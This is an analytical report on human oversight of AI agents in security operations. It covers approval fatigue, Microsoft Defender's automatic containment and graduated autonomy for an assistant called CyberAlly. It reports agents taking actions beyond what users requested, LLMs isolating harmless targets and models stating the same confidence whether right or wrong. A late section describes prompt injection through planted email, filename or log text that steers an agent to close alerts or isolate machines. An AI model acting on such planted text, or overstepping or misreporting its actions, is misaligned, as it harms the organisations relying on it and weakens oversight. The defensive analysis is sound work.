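Automation bias can affect someone reviewing a single request, whereas approval fatigue develops when a person reviews so many that they click "approve" out of habit. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that people trust an agent, let alone that the agent is trustworthy.

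*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that human review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, because a session could otherwise involve hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, for instance by showing a command but not which files it would change. Some reports involved both. Because the reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, they show how approval fails but not how often.

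Because so many security alerts are harmless, even a fairly accurate AI system produces many false positives. Expert graders judged 82 of the 93 randomly selected emails in Bono's collection (88%) to be harmless. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an investigation agent on 794 cases. The agent missed only 14 of 475 real attacks but failed to dismiss 85 of 319 false alarms. If an agent with the same error rates examined 1,000 alerts, 88% of them harmless, it would flag about 116 real attacks and 235 false alarms, so two out of three requests to the reviewer would concern false alarms. This is only a rough estimate because it combines different kinds of alert.

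A reviewer in that position may get used to saying no and eventually reject a real attack. With a much more accurate system, nearly every request would be right, so the reviewer may get used to saying yes. Better accuracy reduces the number of mistakes but could make each remaining mistake harder to catch.

### How much reviewing a team can do

AI systems can also produce more work than people can check. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a trial in which nine government organisations used frontier models to search their public code for security weaknesses. They found 407 in a month, including some that would have let an attacker run code remotely. The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

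Validation was the bottleneck because agents generated possible findings far faster than people could confirm them. When results were poorly filtered, the work of checking them fell to security teams that were already stretched. In one team, six AI stages examined each code repository and tested one another's conclusions, but a person still checked every line and dealt with the false positives. At a hypothetical one hour per finding, one specialist would need about ten working weeks to confirm all 407 findings.

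Containment requests often can't wait a few days for review, as code weaknesses usually can, so a team needs enough analysts to answer them as they arrive. The daily workload is the number of requests multiplied by the minutes each review takes. The table uses invented request counts and an assumed six hours of review per analyst per day. Its two review times come from the studies above. Analysts with advice in Bono's study spent 2.8 minutes on a malicious email, and the median time from opening a ticket to closing it in the university SOC was 11.5 minutes, including interruptions.

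| Requests per day | Minutes per review | Hours of review | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.8 | 14 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 11.5 | 57.5 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 11.5 | 5.75 | About 1 |

A team of four has a combined 24 hours a day for reviewing requests, which is enough for quick checks but not for full investigations. If the analysts spent 11.5 minutes on each request, they would finish about 125 and leave 175 waiting. They could clear the queue by spending 4.8 minutes on each, but they would probably miss more mistakes. Requests also arrive in bursts, so even a team that can handle the daily average will fall behind during a large attack.

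If 5% of the 300 requests are wrong and analysts notice 46% of those, they stop about seven mistakes a day. At 11.5 minutes per request, analysts spend more than eight hours on reviews for each mistake they stop. That time is much easier to justify for payment servers than for laptops.

### Making review more effective

The obvious remedy is to show reviewers the evidence beside the request. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested a version of this with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant triaged 16 simulated alerts that came with an AI recommendation. When participants saw only the system's confidence score, they classified 65% of alerts correctly in an average of 18.4 seconds. When they could also open a short rationale, accuracy rose to 82% and the average time increased only to 19.1 seconds. With a written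 rationale but no score, they classified 71% correctly, and novices sometimes accepted the rationale uncritically.

These results are promising, but Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, does not report accuracy separately for cases where the AI system's recommendation was wrong. The participants may therefore have caught more of its mistakes, or only followed its correct advice more often. *From Text to Trust* found that adding an LLM's analysis made no significant difference to accuracy or overreliance, although the tasks were predicting people's incomes and whether offenders would reoffend.

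Explanations written by an LLM can also be wrong in the same way as its verdict. Banstola and colleagues had their software take screenshots of the pages it consulted, because the LLM could not fabricate these. Analysts had distrusted the earlier text-only reports, and they became much more willing to use the agent after the screenshots were added. The screenshots protect against invented evidence, but not against a bad conclusion or a search in the wrong place. Analysts also may not study the evidence available to them. Bono's analysts could open screenshots, link lists and the full text of every email, but those who had seen a wrong "not malicious" verdict still missed almost half of the attacks.

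A team can find out whether its reviewers are paying attention by rechecking a sample of approvals. This is slow when mistakes are rare, because if 2% of approvals are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain only about two bad ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests planting harmless but incorrect requests as well, and stopping any that are approved from taking effect. It also recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a request.

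The number of planted requests matters. If reviewers catch a share *h* of *n* planted mistakes, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}}$$

If reviewers catch 10 of 20 planted mistakes, the 95% margin of error on their catch rate is about 22 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell a careful team from a careless one. With 100 planted mistakes and the same catch rate, the margin falls to about 10 points. A team could spread the 100 over several months, but the requests containing them would have to look real and would take up reviewers' time.

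*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often over time, rotating staff between tasks, and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from an approval. A falling rate of disagreement could mean that the agent has improved or that reviewers have stopped looking, and planted mistakes can distinguish the two. Bono's experiment shows that planting mistakes works as a measurement, but no result yet shows that planting or rotation makes SOC analysts catch more of them.

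The remaining option is to ask for fewer approvals, so that people have time to consider the ones that matter. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested one way of doing this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed every action individually let through about 40% of those seven. A second group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group let through about 60% of the seven.

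Fewer prompts clearly didn't make the participants more careful. But this is weaker evidence against reserving approval for a few actions than it appears. The participants were not analysts, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, a person approved 133 at the time rather than in advance. A SOC that wants to shorten its queue has to decide more cases in advance, by letting the system take some actions alone and forbidding others. Nobody has measured whether analysts catch more mistakes among the remaining requests.

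## Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption

A SOC that wants fewer approval requests has to let software take some actions alone. Microsoft Defender XDR, a security suite that covers a company's computers, accounts, email and online applications, already has a feature called automatic attack disruption that disables accounts and cuts off machines without asking for approval. Microsoft has extended the feature to all customers of Defender for Endpoint, the part of the suite that protects individual machines. In June 2025, Microsoft (2025) said the feature was disrupting 35,000 incidents a month.

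### From signals to containment

Defender first groups alerts that seem to belong to the same attack. An odd login is weak evidence on its own, but stronger if the same account has also started a suspicious program on a laptop and sent strange emails. According to Microsoft's overview of the feature, Defender combines signals from machines, accounts, email, documents, networks and online applications into a single incident. It then identifies the accounts and devices the attacker controls and contains them.

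The models behind these judgements include decision trees, neural networks and small language models. They choose from a short list of responses, so the system has much less freedom than an LLM agent that plans its own steps. But Microsoft builds and tunes the detectors, and a customer can't read them in advance as it could a playbook.

Microsoft gives a timeline of one incident at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small SOC. A user opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker. At 09:23:20, two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. Defender took 102 seconds to correlate them and choose a response. It found malicious code running on one machine and no sign of the attacker moving to others, so the response was to isolate that machine. The isolation started 14 seconds later and took another 12 seconds.

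The laptop was isolated 128 seconds after first detection, with no analyst involved. However, the user had opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the laptop stayed connected for three to 55 minutes afterwards. A fast response can't shorten the time before detection. Most of the 128 seconds was spent reaching the decision, so requiring even stronger evidence could have slowed the response.

### What Defender can do to an account or a machine

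| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain a device | Blocks communication with a suspicious device |
| Contain an IP address | Stops an unmanaged device at that address from spreading the attack to protected machines |
| Isolate a device | Cuts off most of the device's network traffic, but keeps its connection to security services |
| Contain a user | Stops an account from reaching protected devices and their files |
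| Disable a user | Suspends the account itself |

Containing a user is narrower than disabling one because the account stays active in the company's login system. Containing a user by mistake is therefore less disruptive, but an attacker could presumably still use the account to copy files from an online application. When Defender disables an account that has linked copies in the company's own Windows directory and in Microsoft's cloud directory, it disables both.

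Microsoft also varies the response according to what a mistake would disrupt. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, automatic isolation was still in preview in May 2026 and applied only to employees' workstations. For domain controllers, the servers that manage logins on a Windows network, Microsoft uses a separate framework for critical assets. Defender applies specific blocks to the addresses of such machines, aiming to stop the attack while the business keeps working.

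Even correct containment may not end an attack. Microsoft (2026) describes an intrusion in which Defender acted against five compromised accounts and blocked thousands of login and access attempts. This slowed the attacker considerably, but the attacker had already created extra accounts on several machines, and the attack continued into a fifth day.

### Exclusions and reversals

A customer can exempt user accounts, groups of devices and IP addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* warns against doing so because it weakens protection. To turn off the whole feature, a customer has to open a support case and explain why.

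The automation settings for device groups range from "Full", which handles threats automatically, through several "Semi" levels to "No automated response". According to Microsoft's setup instructions, attack disruption acts without approval even in groups set to "Semi". An administrator could easily miss this, because one of the "Semi" levels requires approval for all remediation actions. Only "No automated response" exempts a group from attack disruption, and it also turns off automated investigation. For a payment server, an administrator can therefore allow automatic containment or prevent it, but can't use these settings to require a person's approval first.

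IT-Administrator's *Preview* describes exclusions that keep chosen programs and network destinations available on an isolated machine, so a company could keep one essential application running. Any exclusion leaves a gap, and an intruder who found an exempt account would have good reason to use it. A team that exempts an account should therefore restrict what the account can do and watch it more closely.

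To reverse an action, an analyst opens it in Defender's Action center and releases the device or re-enables the account. Microsoft advises doing this after investigating the incident and dealing with the threat. Isolation also ends automatically after a set period. If an isolated device stops responding, an administrator can download a script that forces its release. The script works only on that device and only for three days.

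Other software can accidentally undo Defender's actions. For example, some companies run a regular job that makes sure every current employee has an active account. Microsoft warns that such a job could re-enable an account Defender has just disabled, while the attacker still has the password.

### The published precision and speed

Microsoft claims a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions. By "confidence" it means its detectors' precision, the share of detections that turn out to be real attacks, so a detector at 99% is wrong once in every hundred detections. Microsoft measures precision on data from its customers, and decides which detections were real by combining machine-learning outputs, signals from its other products and experts' judgement. It tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them gradually.

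These figures are Microsoft's own, and it cites no outside check of them. It doesn't give the number of detections it examined, the period they came from or the precision of each kind of action. Its method could also miss some errors. If a model misclassifies an administrator's unusual work as an attack, and a related model helps to label the result, Microsoft may count the false positive as a success. Expert review reduces this risk, but Microsoft doesn't say how many cases its experts review.

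In its 2025 post, Microsoft gave a much higher figure, saying that the feature acted only above 99.99% confidence. That would mean one mistake in 10,000 instead of one in 100. The two figures may describe different things, such as the model score required before Defender acts and the precision measured afterward. They are also compatible if 99% is only a guaranteed minimum. Microsoft has not published its method, so the lower figure is the safer one for a customer planning for mistakes.

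The evidence on speed is similar. The 2025 post said Defender halted ransomware attacks in three minutes on average, but didn't say when timing began or how many attacks the average covered. QNET's 128 seconds comes from a single case that Microsoft chose to publish. Both times are far shorter than the 23-minute median that SOC staff reported for picking up an alert, so Defender is probably faster than staff, even if the figures overstate its speed.

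The post also describes a ransomware attack in early 2024 on a company that used Defender on about 2,100 user devices and a competitor's product on about 1,000 servers. In the second wave of the attack, Defender protected more than 99% of the user devices, while the attacker encrypted every server. This is encouraging, but attackers may treat servers differently from user devices, so the case isn't a fair test of the two products. The post's statistics also need some care, because it claims that customers' likelihood of having their files encrypted fell by 300%, and a likelihood can't fall by more than 100%.

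### What a calibrated score would add

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of the alerts with a score of 0.99, about 99% should be real attacks. A team can check this by grouping past alerts by score and counting how many in each group were real.

Microsoft's 99% is an average over detections, which is less informative than a calibrated score for each detection. Suppose Defender acts on 10,000 detections, of which 9,000 concern ransomware and 1,000 concern stolen email accounts. If 99.9% of the ransomware detections and 91% of the email detections are correct, the overall precision is 99%. But at a company with mostly email detections, nearly one action in ten would be wrong. Calibrated scores would show this difference, because the email detections would score around 0.91.

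The team could then require a different score for each asset. An average precision of 99% is more than enough for the laptop in the earlier ransomware example, where the alert needed only a 9% chance of being real. It is too low for the payment server under the slower attack, where the alert needed a 99.75% chance.

Scores that are accurate across all customers combined can still be wrong for one of them, because companies face different numbers of attacks. For example, a detector might catch 90% of malicious logins and wrongly flag one harmless login in a million. At a heavily targeted company with 10 million harmless logins and 1,100 malicious ones in a year, it would raise 990 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so its precision would be 99%. At a quieter company with the same number of harmless logins but only 11 malicious ones, the same detector would raise about 10 correct alerts and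 10 false ones, so its precision would be about 50%.

Confirming very high precision takes a lot of data. If a team reviews 300 automatic actions and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that precision is at least 99%. To be equally confident that precision is at least 99.99%, it would need to review about 30,000 actions and find no mistakes. Microsoft has enough cases to do this, but a company with a few incidents a year never will, so it must rely on Microsoft's measurements.

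### Why the number of actions matters

Even a well-calibrated threshold may need to change as a system takes more actions.

| Actions per month | Wrong actions at 99% precision | Wrong actions at 99.99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | One in about eight years |
| 20,000 | 200 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The middle row is close to Microsoft's volume, since Microsoft reported in its 2025 post that 120,000 compromised accounts were disabled or contained in six months, or 20,000 a month. The number of people wrongly locked out could be higher or lower than the table suggests, because Microsoft measures precision by detection, and one mistaken detection could lead Defender to disable several accounts. The mistakes would be spread over many customers, most of whom would have none in a given month.

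A single organisation that took 100,000 actions a month would struggle with 99% precision. If each of the 1,000 mistakes took half an hour to investigate and reverse, the work would take 500 hours a month, or about three people working full-time. At 100 actions a month, the same precision would mean one mistake and half an hour of work.

One could object that the benefits grow with the number of actions too. If an action is worth taking once at 99% confidence, it should be worth taking 100,000 times. That would be true if every mistake cost the same, but a team can reverse only so many in a day, and beyond that people stay locked out for longer. A team can turn its capacity into a requirement. If it can put right *T* wrong actions a month and the system takes *N* actions, the precision must be at least

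$$1 - \frac{T}{N}$$

A team that can handle five mistakes a month needs 95% precision if the system takes 100 actions a month, and 99.995% if it takes 100,000. A system that waits for near-certainty will miss some attacks and respond later to others, so hiring more people to reverse mistakes may sometimes be the better choice.

### Provoking the defence

All these calculations cover only accidental mistakes, but an attacker can also trigger an automatic response on purpose. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a SANS Institute research paper, describes attackers who trigger containment so that the defensive system locks out legitimate users.

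Enriquez tested the idea in a lab network with 18 user accounts. He simulated an intruder's activity in several of them until it reached Defender's threshold for automatic action. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could get into the domain. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper.

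The lab was tiny, and the result doesn't show how often the technique would work against a large company with well-chosen exclusions. The attacker also needs enough access to make the activity look real. But more precise detection would offer little protection, because Defender is right to flag an account that an intruder really is misusing, and Microsoft would presumably count that detection as correct. A series of individually justified actions can still shut down the company.

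Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that attackers could use unconfigured tools of this kind to slow the response by disrupting administrators' accounts. Analysts can reverse any action Defender takes, but only if someone can still log in. A company can keep an emergency administrator account, exempt it from automatic containment, protect it with a separate login method and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it. Staff should also practise using this account to restore access.

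Enriquez calls for safeguards that consider an account's privileges, and for limits on the system as a whole. Such a limit might stop Defender from disabling the last working administrator account, or make it call a person after it has disabled a certain share of all accounts. In the lab, a 20% limit would have stopped it after three accounts. Like the hourly cap on isolations, this limit would slow the response to a real attack on many accounts.

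Enriquez also saw automatic containment cause trouble in the spring of 2025, at an organisation he doesn't name. An employee entered a password on a phishing site. Within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The security analysts didn't realise Defender had done this and mistook the restrictions for signs of an attack spreading through the company. They started an emergency escalation that reached the security leadership before someone found the cause.

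CSO Online's account mentions no lost production, and Defender had correctly detected the stolen password. The harm came from the analysts' confusion. Defender marks automatic actions with a yellow banner and an "Attack Disruption" tag on the incident page, but these only help if analysts look there first. A team could reduce the risk by sending the on-call analyst a separate message about every automatic action, and by showing new staff what a containment looks like to an employee.

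### Planted text that misleads an AI system

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text where an AI system will read it, such as in the subject of an email, the name of a file or a request to a web server that records it in its log. When an LLM investigates an alert, it receives this text along with the SOC's instructions and has no fully reliable way to keep the two apart. The attacker might write that the activity was an authorised test, so that the agent closes the alert, or that a healthy machine is to blame, so that the agent isolates it.

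An LLM can make this kind of mistake even when nobody is trying to deceive it, as the university SOC's agent did when it misread an alert's reference notes. Microsoft lists prompt injection among the ways AI gives attackers more to attack, but it is unclear how much prompt injection threatens attack disruption. Most of the models Microsoft describes score behaviour, which an attacker can't change just by writing a persuasive sentence. The small language models might be more exposed, depending on their input. Enriquez tested how Defender responds to activity, but not how it responds to planted text.

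Teams can label outside text as untrusted and filter out obvious instructions, but an attacker can keep rewording them until something gets through. Narrower permissions are more dependable. A model without access to tools could read the suspicious email and return only a verdict and a list of links. A separate program would then decide whether to act, and would require evidence the sender couldn't have written, such as a sensor's record of which programs ran. The model could still return a wrong verdict, but it couldn't disable an account.

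The permissions can also depend on what the agent has read. An agent that normally isolates laptops without approval could lose that permission for the rest of an investigation once it opens an outside email. The Security Autonomy Matrix, a published method for setting limits, similarly holds risky actions for approval when the content is untrusted. The reviewer needs to see the original evidence, because if the content has misled the agent, its summary will be misleading too. Bono's analysts often missed phishing emails that the agent had wrongly cleared.

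Limits on containment don't stop a misled agent from closing a real alert. To prevent that, a team could let the agent recommend closure but keep the alert open until a check that doesn't use the suspicious text supports the recommendation. If the agent describes a login as an authorised test, the check could simply be to look for the test in the security team's calendar.

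## CyberAlly: raising autonomy as an AI system earns trust

Microsoft decides in advance what Defender may do without approval. A SOC could instead limit a new AI system to giving advice, then give it more autonomy as it proves reliable. In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) apply this idea by defining five levels of autonomy and a formula for choosing between them. They tried it with an assistant called CyberAlly in exercises simulating attacks on a port.

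### Five levels, from manual work to full autonomy

Each level corresponds to a range of an autonomy score, *A*, which runs from 0 (people do everything) to 1 (the AI system does everything). The idea of using levels comes from the standard that grades self-driving cars.

| Level | *A* | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | Nothing | Read the logs and carry out every response |
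| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | Ranks alerts and recommends actions | Make every decision |
| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | Handles routine detections and prepares responses | Approve critical actions |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | Removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates infected machines | Supervise, and step in when a case is new or uncertain |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | Handles whole incidents, including ransomware containment and recovery | Audit decisions and set policy |

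The ranges leave gaps, so a score of 0.65 or 0.85 belongs to no level. The human roles are also unclear. Mohsin and colleagues put people on the loop at both Level 2 and Level 3, but in their Level 2 example an analyst has to approve the isolation of a critical server, which is in-the-loop control. In the same example, the system starts isolating ordinary machines by itself. A level is therefore of little use unless it specifies which actions and machines it covers.

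### How complexity, risk and trust set the level

The score comes from this formula, whose letters have different meanings from those in the ransomware example:

$$A = 1 - (\lambda_1 C + \lambda_2 R)(1 - T)$$

*C* is the complexity of the task, *R* is its risk and *T* is trust in the AI system, each from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂, also from 0 to 1, set how much complexity and risk count. Human involvement is whatever remains, 1 − *A*. Trust has its own formula:

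$$T = \alpha_1 E + \alpha_2 P + \alpha_3 (1 - U)$$

Here *E* is how well the system explains its decisions, *P* is its past performance and *U* is its uncertainty. The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1.

The paper sets no values for the weights, so this example uses invented ones. All three α weights are equal, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.5. Sorting a phishing report has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.2, while isolating a critical server has a complexity of 0.6 and a risk of 1. The system's explanations are fairly good (*E* = 0.7) and its uncertainty is low (*U* = 0.2). Its trust score is 0.5 with no track record (*P* = 0) and 0.8 with a good one (*P* = 0.9).

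| Task | Track record | *T* | *A* | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a phishing report | None | 0.5 | 0.85 | Between 3 and 4 |
| Sort a phishing report | Good | 0.8 | 0.94 | 4 |
| Isolate a critical server | None | 0.5 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Isolate a critical server | Good | 0.8 | 0.84 | Between 3 and 4 |

The server sensibly gets less autonomy than the phishing report at the same level of trust. But a system with no track record still gets half the maximum trust score for explaining itself and seeming confident, both of which are easy to fake. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, fine-tuned small models to triage alerts and found that they reported a confidence of 0.9 every time, whether or not the answer was correct.

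High trust also cancels risk, because *A* can never be lower than *T* as long as λ₁ and λ₂ add up to no more than 1. A trust score of 0.9 would therefore put every task at Level 4, including wiping a server. If the weights add up to more than 1, *A* can fall below zero, which has no meaning on the scale. A team using the formula would need to add a limit on autonomy for risky actions that applies however high the trust score is.

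The formula is better read as a list of things to consider than as a calculation. Mohsin and colleagues put phishing classification with human review at 0.4 to 0.7, well below both results above, and different guesses about complexity and risk could easily produce a value in that range.

### The trial in a simulated port

*CyberAlly* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its assistant as a system that makes suggestions. A filter removes duplicate alerts and those it classifies as harmless. GPT-4o then looks up related incidents and posts a summary to the defenders' chat, with recommended commands and the reasons for them. People decide whether to open a ticket. One two-day exercise produced more than 60,000 alerts. About 2,500 remained after the researchers excluded background noise, and 210 remained after they removed duplicates.

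The later trial gave CyberAlly more to do. The simulated port had 55 virtual machines. The researchers drew on five exercises, each with four attackers and ten defenders. In one scenario, the attackers tried to falsify readings from the depth sensors that guide ships through a 20 km channel. In the others, they targeted a conveyor belt that loads iron ore and the driverless trains that bring material to the port.

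At first, analysts checked every alert CyberAlly flagged. After it had classified phishing emails and other anomalies accurately for a while, they only supervised its routine classifications. In the later stages of response, it isolated machines and quarantined known threats with partial or full autonomy, under rules of engagement that set out when it could act. Analysts could still reverse its actions, and sometimes did when it blocked something by mistake.

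| Measure | Before | With CyberAlly |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 70% | 35% |
| Time to investigate | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Mean time to respond | 8 hours | 90 minutes |
| Tickets created automatically | 10% | 75% |

These are large improvements, but it's hard to know how much CyberAlly contributed to them. The trial had no comparison group that faced the same attacks without it, and defenders who took part in several exercises would have become faster anyway. The last measure shows only that people used the system.

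The trial provides even less evidence about autonomy. Mohsin and colleagues report that misclassifications were rare, but not how many containment actions CyberAlly took alone or how many of those were wrong. They also set no standard in advance for moving it up a level. Analysts simply became more comfortable with it, which could mean that it had earned their trust or that they had begun to over-rely on it.

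It is unclear how much autonomy CyberAlly had. The paper places it at Level 2 in the discussion but says in the list of lessons that it reached Level 3 for low-risk tasks. In the train scenario, however, CyberAlly isolated the controllers that regulate speed and unloading before suggesting an inspection. Few people would call that low-risk on a real railway. A mistake in the simulation could not stop a real train, so neither the analysts nor the researchers had to find out how much harm one would have done.

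### Whether good triage justifies containment

CyberAlly earned much of its trust by sorting alerts, and was then allowed to isolate machines. But a good triage system flags doubtful alerts, because missing a real attack is worse than raising a false alarm. A system that isolates machines just as readily will take healthy ones offline.

The agent in *SIR-Bench* missed only 0.7% of real brute-force attacks, in which someone guesses passwords until one works, but it failed to dismiss 39% of the false alarms. An analyst would find that agent useful for sorting alerts. If it could also disable accounts, it would lock out many people who had forgotten their passwords.

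*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested containment by giving four LLMs 40 simulated incidents each. In each incident, an attacker moved from a phishing email to stealing data, and text was planted to mislead the defender. The LLMs could search logs, isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts. Whenever they acted, they identified the real threat. But they also acted against harmless targets, and between 45% and 82.5% of the incidents included at least one wrong containment action.

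| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Wrong action, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Barnes describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partly calibrated because it waited longer and made fewer mistakes. The last column, calculated from the other two, suggests that most of this advantage came from acting less often, since Sonnet was about as likely as the others to target something harmless when it did act. Three of the four models took most of their containment actions without first fetching trusted evidence about the target, and DeepSeek took nearly half of its actions that way.

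Newer models, which may show more restraint, have replaced all four. The prompt also listed every containment tool with examples, which could have encouraged the models to use them. Still, a team that scored the four models only on whether they found the attacker would have given them perfect scores.

Canale measured the trade-off in a simulated company with 200 employees. When software acted automatically on an LLM's verdicts, it contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes. When a person reviewed every alert, the company contained 32 attacks, but the median time rose to 28.7 minutes and the number of reviews rose from 6 a day to 76. About 2 of the 16 automatic actions each day hit harmless activity, an error rate of about 12.5%, far above the one or two per cent that Slankamenac thought leaders might accept.

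Good triage is still a reasonable condition for considering containment, since a system that mistakes backup jobs for ransomware shouldn't isolate anything. The condition is hard to meet. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, each of the five existing approaches missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts in a set of 1,247. Meeting it only qualifies a system to start building a separate record for each kind of containment action.

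### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose a system has isolated *n* machines without a mistake. If its true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is good unless *n* is very small.

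Published error-free records usually cover few alerts. The LLM in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* made no mistakes on its six alerts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 50 false alarms in one test set. In Canale's system, a fixed policy sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, so Gemini 4 made the final decision on only 25 of the 127 attacks detected, and it missed none of those 25.

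| Clean record | True error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 alerts (*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*) | 39% |
| 25 attacks (Canale) | 12% |
| 50 false alarms (*Before You Hand Over the Wheel*) | 6% |
| 300 cases | 1% |
| 1,200 cases | 0.25% |

Canale then ran the same system on three new simulated periods, and Gemini 4 lost four attacks. The first result had not ruled out such losses, and it also depended on a generous definition of a mistake. In the first test, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, and those attacks stayed visible only because other alerts about them remained open.

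The more harm a mistake would do, the longer the record needs to be. If leaders will accept one wrong laptop isolation in a hundred, 300 isolations without a mistake are enough, and a company that isolates 500 laptops a year could collect them in about seven months. Isolating the payment server under the slower attack required a 99.75% chance that the alert was real. Meeting that standard would take 1,200 isolations of comparable servers without a mistake, or a century of isolations at one a month. A single mistake would raise the requirement to about 1,900.

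Even if the system isolated such a server 300 times without a mistake, its error rate could still be as high as 1%. If a mistake costs $2 million, that is an expected loss of up to $20,000 each time the system isolates a server. Earned trust therefore works well for frequent actions whose mistakes cost little, where the team had less to fear to begin with, and hardly at all for rare actions whose mistakes are expensive.

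A team can collect evidence faster by running the system in what *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) calls "shadow" mode, in which an agent drafts each action but never carries it out. Analysts can then compare the drafts with what they did themselves. Exercises can supply more cases, as they did at the simulated port.

Both methods are limited because the calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. If 300 laptops catch the same malware in one afternoon, isolating them correctly is closer to one success than to 300. Attackers also look for methods that the defence hasn't seen, so a system with an excellent record on past attacks could do very poorly against new ones. Canale's system detected 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17% of attacks of the types left out.

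### What a model update does to an earned record

An AI system's track record applies only to the version that produced it. Vendors replace their models every few months, and the new version may make different mistakes even if it is better on average.

In *DEFENGRAPH*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2026), who include several of CyberAlly's developers, tested a newer assistant on 24 attack cases in the same simulated port. They changed only the LLM and kept the surrounding software the same. Four of the 127 actions the assistant proposed with Qwen 3 (3%) would have disrupted harmless services, compared with 11 of 111 with DeepSeek R1 (10%). The counts are small, but a team that had come to trust the assistant with Qwen 3 could have tripled the error rate by switching to DeepSeek R1.

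The wrong proposals included disconnecting an important workstation from the network because a registry setting had changed, and blocking remote access after a harmless connection error. Wang and colleagues conclude that human defenders would easily catch such faults and that the assistant is "not a standalone decision-maker". That is a more cautious role than CyberAlly had in the final stages of its trial.

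Retraining can also make the same model worse. Canale trained a small model to triage alerts, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts. The original model wrongly closed 36% of alerts for attack types missing from its training, and all six retrained versions did worse, wrongly closing between 43% and 86%. In a separate run where training covered every attack type, the same technique cut wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that an update improved its model even if the update left customers less safe against unfamiliar attacks.

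Stored data also affects what an assistant recommends. When Wang and colleagues cleared their assistant's memory of earlier tickets before each exercise, the share of the defenders' actions that it also recommended fell from 72% to 37% with GPT-4o. So a track record covers the whole configuration, including the model, its instructions, its tools and the data it can consult.

Discarding the whole record after each update would be too strict, because it is still evidence about the parts that haven't changed, such as the detection rules and the procedure for undoing an action. A team can keep a library of past incidents, run the new version on them and compare its decisions with the correct ones. If it gets 300 independent cases right, the 3/*n* bound is again about 1%. The team should hold some of those cases back from the vendor, since a model trained on the answers will look better than it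 is. Until the test is complete, the new version can run in shadow mode or ask for approval.

### Narrower promotion and automatic demotion

Later designs for graduated autonomy mostly drop the single trust score. In *The Agentic Company OS*, each skill has its own trust level, so a sales agent can qualify leads freely but only draft contract terms. Sensitive actions, such as legal commitments and large refunds, need approval however well the agent does elsewhere. Mohsin and colleagues' formula lacks this limit. In a SOC, it would prevent an agent from earning permission to isolate the payment server by sorting phishing reports well, however many it handled.

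Demotion has also become easier than promotion. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent moves up only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, but it moves down automatically when its work gets worse. The asymmetry makes sense because wrongly promoting an agent may cause an outage, which is worse than the analyst time lost by wrongly demoting one. *Soei* (2026), which deals with coding agents, also reduces an agent's autonomy if a new model fails tests that the old one passed.

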